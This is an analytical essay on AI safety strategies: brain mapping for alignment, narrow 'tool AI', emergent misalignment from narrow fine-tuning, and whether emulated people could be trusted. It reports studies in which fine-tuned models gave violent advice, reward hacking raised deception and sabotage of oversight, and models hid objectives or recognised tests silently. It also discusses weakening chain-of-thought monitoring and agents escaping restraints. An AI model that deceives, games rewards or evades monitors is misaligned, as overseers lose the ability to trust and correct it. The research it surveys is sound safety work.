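A wiring map of the whole brain would probably help researchers understand the Steering Subsystem more than the cortex. The cortex seems to use roughly the same learning method throughout, and neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on it. A whole-brain map would add little to what smaller studies could show about a patch of cortex, and it would show the wiring at one moment rather than how the wiring changes during learning. The Steering Subsystem is more like a collection of several thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Laboratories work out perhaps ten of these groups a year, a rate at which 3,000 would take 300 years. A wiring map would not identify the group responsible for compassion, but it could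 show which groups were worth studying first.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They say that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that without a map of these structures, safety researchers have to rely on trial and error. One of the researchers' main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people approve or disapprove of a model's answers. Marblestone and Payne argue that this trains the model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals untouched. Payne is not a neutral judge, because he also wrote the 2024 plan for a barcoded mouse connectome, but existing maps do have this gap. The two best-known maps of mammalian brain tissue, one from a mouse and one from a human,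 both cover pieces of cortex, the part Byrnes would prefer people to leave alone.

Critics answer that a project aimed at emulation would map the cortex along with everything else, and that publishing the map would make partial emulations easier for others to build. They add that human cortex might differ from mouse cortex in ways that suggest new ideas for AI. They put even more weight on the history of AI safety, in which many researchers have promised a large gain in safety for a small gain in capability. In their view, the results have been bad and funders have been unable to tell the good proposals from the others. They think funders do better to look elsewhere, even though there is probably a good proposal among them.

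The critics' deepest objection is that a map of human drives may not solve the hard part of alignment, which is knowing whether a very capable AI's values would survive if it rewrote itself. They doubt that anyone can know this without studying how intelligence works, so research that is safe because it avoids that subject may also be unhelpful.

A bad record is a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular map would help. These answers also give little reason to oppose a project limited to mapping the brain's wiring, because the critics themselves think such a project would not lead to an emulation by itself. Their argument is mainly about projects that attempt a full emulation.

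Byrnes's own work raises a more practical difficulty. A wiring diagram of the region he most wants to map would miss the mechanism behind its oxytocin pulses, though molecular labels like LICONN's might supply some of the missing information. Even a basic human connectome is also unlikely before the 2040s. If general AI arrives in the next few years, that would be too late to influence it. A map of the mouse hypothalamus could come much sooner, but mice may lack some of the social drives that people most want to understand.

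If the aim is alignment, it makes sense to map the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. This would keep nearly all the benefit Byrnes describes and avoid much of what the critics fear.

### What neuroscience has given AI so far

The dispute is partly about how often discoveries in neuroscience lead to advances in AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay sceptical of emulation's usefulness, sorts 20 major advances in neural networks by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two owed it a lot: the original idea of a neural network, which it dates to 1958, and the convolutional networks of 1989, which process images. Five had a weak connection and 13 had none.

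All five of the advances dated after 2015 are among the 13:

- the transformer, the design behind today's language models;
- mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each input;
- scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with size and data;
- diffusion models, which generate images;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Temporal-difference learning is one of the weak connections between brain research and AI. In this method, a program corrects an earlier prediction using a later one, without waiting for the final result. The method came from psychology and mathematics in 1988, and in 1997 neuroscientists used it to explain their data on dopamine neurons, which seem to do something similar. People often get the direction of influence wrong and cite the method as an idea from the brain because of this similarity.

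The list reflects one writer's judgment, and counting advances treats them as equally important, even though the other 19 could not have happened without the first neural networks. Still, it is hard to think of a major advance from the past decade that would overturn the pattern.

Brain mapping has contributed even less. No connectome is known to have contributed to a leading AI model of 2025 or 2026, although companies do not disclose everything about how they build their models. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the October 2026 study that tested fly wiring on cognitive tasks. The fly's wiring performed better than a scrambled version, but the study did not show that it outperforms the designs AI companies use.

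AI now helps brain research more than brain research helps AI. Jain and Lichtman (2026) review two decades of connectomics and argue that AI will drive much of the field's future progress. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system that joins up fragments of neurons, is already an example.

Brain research's effect on AI over the past decade may not predict its effect over the next, because neuroscientists have never had good data on how synapses change across a whole circuit during learning. AI has also been weak at lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. If brain research produces a breakthrough for AI, continuous learning is a likely area for it, and Flourish is working on that.

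### How much sooner?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up general AI. Let T be the number of years until general AI, c the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, S the yearly spending on relevant neuroscience and I the investment. Over the whole period, neuroscience contributes cT years of progress, and the investment makes up I/(ST) of the spending. The speed-up is therefore

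cT × I/(ST) = cI/S.

T cancels, so the answer is the same whether general AI is five years away or 50. The central estimate uses 3% for c and 7% for I/S, which gives 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high estimate is about 4 days.

The figure for c is the hardest to defend. According to the essay, neuroscience might deserve 20% of the credit over the whole history of AI, on a generous count, but about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. The most likely value of c is zero, but the average is 3% because there is some chance of a much larger contribution. The high estimate is 10%, which would follow, for example, from a 20% chance each decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, an average of one year per decade.

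The figure for S is uncertain too. The essay puts relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion a year when it calculates I/S, but elsewhere it uses $2–4 billion for much the same category. The larger figure would cut the estimate to less than half a day.

The critics' best objection is that the calculation assumes emulation funding speeds up AI no more than average neuroscience funding does. They think emulation research is unusually dangerous because it aims at whatever makes the brain intelligent. If each dollar sped up AI ten times as much as the average, the central estimate would rise to eight days and the high one to more than a month. By the original calculation, Flourish's $500 million would bring general AI forward by about four days. Its investors presumably expect a larger effect, though they may be betting on cheaper AI rather than faster progress.

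A full human emulation might cost $30 billion, 300 times the investment in the estimate. If the effect grew in proportion, the project would bring general AI forward by nearly eight months. But a project of that size would spend most of its money over decades, so general AI might arrive before much of the research could affect it.

A $100 million project with a real chance of helping alignment, such as a map of the mouse hypothalamus, is worth doing even if it brings dangerous AI forward by a day or even a week. The estimate is much less reassuring for a project to measure how synapses change in a working cortex. Nobody has had such data before, so the historical record is weak evidence of what AI developers could do with it.

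## How far limiting AI to particular tasks makes it safe

One way to avoid the dangers of general AI is to build only systems that each do a particular job. A program that only reads X-rays seems unlikely to take over the world. But many of the jobs people want AI to do are much broader, and it is unclear how much of the safety remains once a system is good enough to do them.

### The case for narrow systems

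Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the most detailed early case, in arguing for many separate AI services. The safety argument has four premises:

1. A narrow system knows little outside its task and can do little outside it.
2. People can test it thoroughly.
3. It has no use for long-range goals.
4. When it fails, the damage stays local.

An AI system cannot reveal or act on a fact that is missing from everything it receives, in training and in use, unless it can infer that fact. It can infer some missing facts, but nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics data that contained no language. A system built for one task may also lack other abilities because of their cost. Engineers who optimise it for that task have no reason to pay for unrelated skills, just as the designer of a racing car leaves out the seats a bus needs.

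Testing is easier partly because a released system can stay fixed. People keep learning on the job, but engineers can separate an AI's training from its use, so customers get the version the engineers tested. Having many copies also helps. If N copies of a driving system share their experience, and engineers correct each new kind of error as soon as one copy makes it, the chance that a particular copy makes that error is at most 1/N, or one in 100,000 for a fleet of 100,000 cars.

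Bostrom and others have long argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both would help it succeed. Drexler replies that AI services have limited goals, which they must achieve by a deadline with limited resources. For example, a translation program with one second to produce a sentence would translate worse if it used part of that second to plan how to acquire a data centre.

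The same limits are supposed to contain failures. If a system's task covers one document or one road junction, and its training penalises side effects, it gains nothing by changing anything outside that document or junction.

### Removing part of a dangerous combination

Two more recent proposals attribute the danger to a combination of properties, so removing one might be enough to prevent it. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025) argues against building general AI and superintelligence and proposes "tool AI" instead. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he named three properties: intelligence that matches or exceeds a human's, generality across many fields, and the autonomy to pursue goals. The essay's website says nobody should build systems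 that combine high levels of all three until their makers can guarantee that the systems are secure.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give a similar list: intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions a system can take. They think an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most such disasters. A narrow system has limited intelligence. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and restricts the actions to answering questions.

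One part of a Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use the theories to estimate probabilities. If T is a theory and D the data, the probability that some action causes harm is

P(harm | D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | T),

added up over all the theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one implies a 90% chance of harm while the other implies none. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 45%. A system that settled on a single theory might pick the wrong one and report no danger at all. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to use Scientist AI to check the plans of other AIs and block any whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. They acknowledge that the methods for weighing theories had so far worked only in specialised fields, with theories short enough for a small network to generate.

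Scientist AI's designers restrict its goals and actions, but its knowledge could cover every subject, so it is not task-specific. A narrow system's designers restrict its knowledge. People often treat these limits as the same, but some of the objections below apply to only one of them.

### Misuse

None of the four premises covers people who want to do harm. A model that helps chemists design drugs has to distinguish harmful molecules from harmless ones, and a model that designs useful proteins could in principle design dangerous ones. Both can be as narrow as AlphaFold. The better such a model is in its field, the more it could help someone who wants to do harm, because that person supplies the goal and does the rest of the work.

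Drexler accepts this and hopes that other AI services will help people detect attackers and defend against them. Bengio and colleagues list bioweapons and tailored propaganda among the possible misuses of Scientist AI. They propose using a second copy of the system to judge each question and answer and block the risky ones, but add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. Aguirre's more recent proposals, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, include legal liability and limits on access.

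Limiting a model to one task makes misuse easier to manage. A protein model can't write fraudulent emails, and its supplier can check the identity of a few thousand laboratories more easily than a chatbot company can vet all its users. But those checks stop working once someone has a copy of the model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence against the premise about knowledge comes from experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one task changes its behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code with security flaws. When they then asked it about unrelated things, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to make money, or called for the eradication of humanity.

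How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In two controls described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the training strengthened the general character of an assistant who secretly harms its users.

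Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The team also found a pattern of activity inside the models that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

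Training a model on bad advice tends to have a larger effect than training it on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance data and 27.3% after sports data, on 168 prompts outside those fields.

Developers would not deliberately train a product on bad advice, but *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also lists reward hacking among the triggers. Reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat the tests that score it, is a familiar problem in the reinforcement learning that produces coding specialists. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, reward hacking on real coding tasks increased a model's deception and its attempts to sabotage oversight, but did not make it broadly malicious.

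Other researchers have found the effect less dependable. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models fine-tuned on secure code. Insecure code raised GPT-4o's score for deception by 23 percentage points. But only two of 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs the researchers could have stopped early enough to avoid it and still kept at least 90% of the skill they were training.

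*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results are sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as response length. In *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta and colleagues trained a model on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, comparable to some published rates for models trained on malicious code. This casts doubt on the idea of a hidden evil character. But if harmless training on a narrow subject can produce that many misaligned answers, narrow training is even less reliable than the original experiment suggested.

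### What the tests miss

Emergent misalignment also makes testing harder, since a tester can no longer check only the task a model was trained for. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, the score is

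Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that the model has used up. For example, a rise from 60% to 77% gives 0.17 ÷ 0.40 = 0.425.

The scores, averaged over behaviours and datasets, ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, though the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen because of its unusual design. Model size made no clear difference, contrary to what Schreiber and Goldstein found. Fine-tuning also made Ministral less capable, so some of its bad answers could be mistakes, and its score may be too high.

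The averages can mislead. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the standard eight questions, yet it raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. A company that ran only the standard test would have concluded that nothing had changed. A narrow system is easier to test only if the tester knows the range of its behaviour, and a fine-tuned general model's behaviour could extend to almost any subject.

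### Why AlphaFold is different

Defenders of narrow AI can fairly reply that none of the models in these experiments was narrow. Each was a general model trained on a vast range of human writing, and a little extra training brought out something that was already there. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activity inside a model before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from protein structures and sequences, so it has no opinions about humanity that bad training could distort, and no way to express any.

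Developers who notice that fine-tuning for a particular task has damaged a model can also repair it. Wang and colleagues restored a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on only 200 harmless examples.

The reply works for systems that engineers train for one task from the beginning. It works less well for products like SWE-2, the coding specialist that Cognition made from a general model. It also weakens part of Drexler's case. Drexler thought a system could know a great deal about the world, as a translation program might need to, and still keep safely to its task. That may be achievable, but these experiments suggest it doesn't happen automatically.

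### Failures that spread

A narrow system can also cause trouble elsewhere even when it works as intended. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gives the example of navigation apps. These only offer advice, but so many drivers follow it that the apps change the traffic they predict.

Braess's paradox shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 4,000 drivers commute by one of two routes. Each route includes a main road that always takes 45 minutes and a bridge that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 20 minutes and the whole trip takes 65. Then an app finds a back street that connects the two bridges in almost no time. Crossing both bridges takes only 40 minutes at first, so the app recommends it. Once all 4,000 drivers follow the advice, each bridge takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80, which is 15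 minutes longer than before. The app is still giving each driver the best available advice, because a trip using a main road would now take 85 minutes.

Speed can also make a failure more damaging. In 2012 faulty software that only traded shares lost Knight Capital, an American financial firm, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern points out that trading firms can't have many people checking each decision, so losses can mount before anyone understands the problem. A narrow system can make fewer kinds of mistake, but the damage also depends on how many people rely on it and how fast it acts.

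### Narrow systems joined together

Drexler always intended narrow services to add up to general ability, and he writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that call on one another could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, or someone could assemble an agent deliberately. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly queries a Scientist AI about what an agent would do to reach some goal, takes that action and feeds back the result. The combined system has a goal even though the Scientist AI still has none.

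Drexler replies that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, so limits on each part still limit the whole. He also argues that services from different developers, with different training, can check one another and are less likely to collude than copies of one system, and that people can watch which services a system uses. If a program that organises food production called on a service for making nerve poisons, that alone should trigger a warning, even if nobody could read the program's inner workings.

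These replies work best when one organisation runs all the services. If the services belong to several companies, each company may see only a request that looks harmless. Bengio and colleagues, who think narrow agents might be safe to operate, also warn that such agents could collude.

### Why tools turn into agents

Even if narrow tools are safer, people may not choose them. Gwern argues that AI agents, which act on their own, will usually outperform tools that leave the decisions to people.

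One reason to remove people from the work is economic. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking the result. If the AI becomes 90 times faster, its part takes six minutes, and checking takes up 91% of the total time. Speeding up the AI further would save little time, but removing the person would make the job 11 times faster. The person may also stop improving the result. In chess tournaments that allowed people to use computers, human judgment was valuable at first, but by around 2007 players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes.

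Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem. It can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. That conclusion depends on the agent having enough data to learn when not to act, and it leaves out the harm from mistakes the agent makes while it learns.

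The evidence from 2025 was mixed. Cal Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes how that year failed to become the expected "Year of the AI Agent". The Decoder responds that the important change was in the models, which developers now train to act as agents. In an August 2026 Fortune article, the investment firm Northzone wrote that a tool requiring supervision "simply cannot compete" with a product that does months of work in a weekend. Northzone had invested in such products, so it is hardly neutral, but investments like these are part of the pressure Gwern describes.

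People are still useful supervisors, however, as the frequent interventions by OpenAI's researchers show. Drexler also distinguishes quick tactical decisions from strategic ones. A trading firm gains from acting within a microsecond, but a government deciding whether to go to war has time to evaluate advice and little reason to hand the decision to an AI. This is reassuring about the largest decisions, but less so about the thousands of smaller ones in business and software, where Gwern's argument is strongest and only rules or liability are likely to stop companies from handing them over.

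### What has to be limited

A general agent given a narrow job, such as processing refunds, is still a general agent. Narrowness protects people only if the limits apply to what the system learned, what it can use and what other software lets it do.

| What to limit | A limit that protects | A weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training only on protein structures and sequences | Fine-tuning a general model on questions about proteins |
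| Tools | No means of running code or reaching the internet | An instruction not to do so |
| Permissions | A payment system that rejects refunds above $100 | Telling the agent to keep refunds small |
| Connections | A fixed list of programs that may call the system | Assuming that it works alone |

The protective limits don't depend on the system's good behaviour. With a cap in the payment system, a misaligned refund agent could still mislead customers or approve many small false claims, but it couldn't empty the company's account. The cap has to be secure against the agent as well as outsiders, because a general agent that is good at finding software flaws might find one in the software that restrains it. Limits on training data are stronger in this respect, since a system that has never learned about software can't look for flaws in it.

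Those stronger limits are practical for proteins or chess, where a specialist can learn everything it needs from data about its own subject. They are much harder to apply to programming, law or research, because the strongest systems for that work start from broad training, as even the specialist SWE-2 did. Developers of AI for these jobs therefore have to rely on limiting tools and permissions, which also makes an agent less useful. For example, a programming agent that can't run code is safer but can't test its own work.

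## Whether an emulated person could be trusted

Limits on tools and permissions are for AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Some supporters of emulation hope to rely less on such limits by copying someone people already trust. A faithful copy of a kind person would also be kind, even if its builders understood the brain's parts but not how the whole thinks. They wouldn't have to know what kindness is or how a brain produces it.

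Eth contrasts this with AI built from scratch, whose makers would have to specify values such as fairness in a form the machine could understand. Specifying values looks easier now than in 2017, since language models can discuss fairness at length, but getting a model to act on them reliably is a separate problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment is not solved.

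The argument for trusting an emulation because it is human has five premises:

1. The scan captures whatever in the brain holds the person's values.
2. The copy stays faithful for months, and not only for seconds.
3. The person was trustworthy in the first place.
4. The copy remains trustworthy if someone duplicates it, speeds it up or isolates it, or if it can edit itself.
5. Other people can check.

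### What the scan has to capture

A person's values depend on the innate drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem as well as on what the cortex has learned, and those drives rely heavily on chemicals that a map of the brain's wiring does not show. An emulation that reproduced the cortex well but the hypothalamus poorly might remember its children's birthdays but feel nothing for the children.

Medicine offers milder examples. Some people who take dopamine agonists, drugs for Parkinson's disease that imitate dopamine, begin to gamble compulsively, and often stop when a doctor reduces the dose. Too much thyroid hormone can make a calm person anxious and irritable. An emulation with slightly wrong dopamine receptors might recognise its friends, do its old job well and take risks that the original would have refused. Doctors can compare a patient's behaviour before and after treatment, but the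 emulation's makers would have no original left to compare it with.

Eth replies that brains tolerate small errors. The drugs partly support this, since most people who take them do not become gamblers. But an emulation would contain many small errors at once. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects that software changes designed to mimic drugs or brain surgery would leave most emulations impaired or mentally ill. Severe impairment is easy to notice. An error that damages a person's conscience but leaves their intelligence intact would be worse, and critics of emulation research see no reason why the two should always fail together.

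The first human emulation may also not be a copy of any one person, if its builders combine data from many people as Schons expects. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation, Emma, who starts as an average of thousands of volunteers' brains and is at first too incoherent to have beliefs. Her makers adjust her by trial and error until she can think. Emma's character comes partly from these adjustments, however decent the volunteers were, so the inherited-values argument applies only to a person emulation.

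### Human for thirty seconds

Builders who can't measure how synapses change in a living brain may be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning. Critics object that this weakens the reason for trusting the emulation, because each gap filled this way replaces part of the person with something trained only to function. Many learning rules would let a copy function, but most of them differ from the human one, and it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to train it to work the way a human does.

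Suppose a copy has the right wiring and the right fast responses, but its rule for changing synapses came from a network trained to make it learn efficiently. Over 30 seconds the rule hardly matters, and an old friend would notice nothing. Four weeks, however, contain 80,640 half-minutes. Let e be the small amount by which each half-minute of learning moves the copy away from the person the original would have become, and let D be the distance at which friends would say that this is somebody else. If e is one ten-thousandth of D, there are at least three possible outcomes:

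- **Random errors** partly cancel out. They grow with the square root of the number of steps, so after four weeks the copy has moved about 284e, or 3% of D.
- **Errors in one direction** add up to 80,640e, eight times D. The copy passes D after three and a half days.
- **Errors that the brain corrects** level off. If it removes 1% of the accumulated error every half-minute, the copy never moves further than 100e, or 1% of D.

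The numbers are invented, but they show why a short test is not enough, because all three copies look the same after 30 seconds. The second outcome is the most worrying for a rule trained on usefulness, because the training would tend to push the copy in the same direction each time, towards whatever it rewarded.

Faster computers would make long tests easier. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people, so an emulation would experience four weeks in about 40 minutes. But no ordinary human could hold a conversation at that speed. The copy would have to spend the test alone, with other emulations, or in a simulated world, and might change in ways it wouldn't among friends.

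The critics' objection is stronger for some uses of machine learning than for others. When a network learns from recordings of real neurons to estimate a neuron's properties from its image, its training at least targets the biological values. Training a model to perform a task can sometimes find those values too. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) set the unknown values in a wiring-based model of the fly's visual system by training it to detect motion, and many of its neurons then responded much as real ones do. The measured wiring had ruled out many other solutions, and the team could check the model against earlier experiments. Nobody has comparable data on how a human brain's synapses change over weeks, so the critics seem to be right about slow learning.

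### Choosing the person

Eth expects the first emulated people to be more ethical than average, because the public would debate whom to choose and more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. This may be true of a publicly funded project that uploads only one person. But Eth accepts that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded, and once emulations compete for work, the market will select for profitability rather than ethics.

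Other kinds of selection would start earlier. If the scan kills the volunteer, it will attract people who tolerate extreme risk. Employers may also prefer people who don't mind having their copies deleted. Such people are not very rare, at least among philosophers. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third accepted, or leaned towards, the view that someone survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. These traits don't make a person untrustworthy, but selecting for them doesn't select for good character.

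Copying also makes the choice of each person more important. Suppose that after careful screening there is still a 1% chance that a candidate would abuse power. An organisation that hires 1,000 different people can expect about ten abusers, with 990 colleagues who might report them. An organisation that runs 1,000 copies of one person will probably have no abusers, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 would be abusers. Copying several unrelated people would restore some of the protection. Shulman similarly proposes that treaties between rival states use inspection teams with copies from each side, where any member could raise the alarm.

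### When a person becomes software

A single emulation running at human speed is not much of a threat. Eth points out that the world already had seven billion human-level minds in 2017, and none had taken it over. This is a good reply to fears about the first emulation when it is new, but a weaker one once there are many fast copies. A thousand copies running at 1,000 times human speed would do a million years of thinking in a year.

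No human being has had that kind of power, so ordinary evidence of good character may not predict how an emulated person would behave. Power changes people, and some rulers behave well only until nobody can remove them. An emulation might also be cut off from the family and colleagues who would normally tell it that it was going wrong. Even the critics who think a true human emulation would be worth the risk expect that it could be corrupted if it became vastly more intelligent. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a summary of a Carboncopies workshop, records Koene raising the possibility that the only person uploaded is a bad actor from the start.

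Shulman describes how competition could change emulations even if everyone began with good intentions. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short job and delete that copy afterwards. This might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. The owner could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. These methods work best with a "superorganism", Shulman's term for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

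As copies multiply, wages fall until they barely cover the rent on a computer. Even a modest productivity advantage then lets one group outbid the others for computing power. Emulations that object to deletion are displaced, and the survivors are under pressure to accept edits that raise their output but risk insanity or altered values. At the Carboncopies workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations concerned with AI safety, worried about an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human. He asked what would happen if giving up part of one's humanity brought an advantage.

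A superorganism might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by suffering retaliation that kills 90% of its own population. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies and might regard the loss as routine.

These outcomes depend on fierce competition, which governments could restrict, though Shulman thinks rivalry between countries would make restrictions hard to maintain. Replacing copies with saved versions is also the best protection against drift. If an operator does this every day, a copy has only 2,880 half-minutes to change. With the invented numbers above, even errors that all went in one direction would take it less than a third of the way to D. But the copy loses everything it learned that day, which is acceptable for routine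 work but not for research.

Keeping an emulation's motives stable is useful only if the saved motives are good and the people who control the saved copy use it well. Shulman notes that billions of identical copies could staff an army, a police force and a civil service. These copies could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

Self-editing is harder to make safe. Eth argues that emulated people would avoid changes that turned them into someone they didn't want to be. That works if they can foresee the effects, but if engineers copied a brain without understanding it as a whole, the emulated person wouldn't understand it either. Emulated people could make random changes to copies of themselves and keep the improvements, but most changes would do harm, so the search would produce many damaged minds. Anyone willing to continue such a search would probably be someone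 others should worry about. Copying is attractive because it doesn't require understanding the whole brain, but improving a brain without that understanding is dangerous. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon does not see emulation as a stable end state, though it may help people build safe AI.

An outsider could also edit an emulated person. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that developing the technology openly should make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be secured, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. A thief with a copy of a person could then alter it in private until it cooperated. They tentatively favoured openness. That looks riskier in 2026, now that AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, as Lindsey (2026) reports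 in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

### Looking inside a person and a model

Supporters of emulation fairly point out that humans are a known kind of mind. Eth thinks psychology and psychiatry would make antisocial tendencies easier to find in an emulation than in an AI built from scratch. Shulman also suggests testing emulations in staged situations and observing their software directly. A tester could restart the same person from the same moment 1,000 times and offer a different bribe each time, with the person remembering none of the earlier offers.

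The obvious weakness of behavioral tests is that an intelligent person who suspects one can behave well until it is over. AI models can do this too, so testers will want to examine the internal workings of either kind of mind.

An emulation is software, so its operators could read the state of every simulated neuron, just as researchers can read every number in an AI model. People who expect AI models to be easier to inspect point out that instruments reach only a small part of a living brain, but that limit would not apply to an emulation. The operators would have more to read, since a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, about 36 times the number of parameters in Kimi K3, and they would lack the years of practice that researchers have had with AI models.

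Another advantage models have had over people is that they often write out their reasoning before they act. A second AI can check this text for signs of trouble, and nobody has such a record of a human's thoughts. But this advantage is shrinking because models can solve harder problems without writing anything down, so their written reasoning doesn't have to reveal as much. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best of the earlier models.

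AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. That forecast is based on imperfect measures of how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write.

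Researchers can still examine a model's internal activity, and some tools now translate it into sentences. These tools have revealed models that recognised a test without mentioning it. A full explanation of how a model works is much further off. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now puts more effort into nearer-term safety problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical aims. The makers of AI models therefore have only a limited understanding of the whole system despite complete access to its parts, and the makers of an emulation would be in much the same position.

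In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested which kinds of access help people uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to have one and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, did not. Searching the training data was among the most useful methods. For an emulated person, the closest equivalent to training data is everything they experienced in their life, most of which nobody recorded.

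AI models are probably still easier to inspect than emulations. The gap could close if their written reasoning stops being informative. Investigators would then depend mainly on tools for reading internal activity, and similar tools might work on an emulation. An emulated person could also help by honestly describing their thoughts, as volunteers in brain-imaging studies do.

### What testing would do to the person

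Thorough testing has a moral limit, because an emulation may be a person. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways a company could wrong Emma while making her safe, seven of which correspond closely to safety measures.

| Safety measure | How it may wrong Emma |
|---|---|
| Monitoring her thoughts without telling her | Surveillance |
| Making her believe that she has escaped, to see what she does | Deception |
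| Erasing memories and adjusting her goals after a bad choice | Brainwashing |
| Testing her under bereavement, betrayal or exclusion | Inflicting suffering |
| Keeping her in a sealed virtual environment | Confinement |
| Blocking her ability to improve herself | Stunting |
| Deleting versions that fail | Destruction |

The other three are creating her only to be used, making her work without pay or free consent, and giving her no say in the rules she lives under. There may also be harms that no biological human can suffer or imagine. In the story, about ten million years of experience go into correcting Emma's goals before her first limited release, so any mistreatment happens on an enormous scale.

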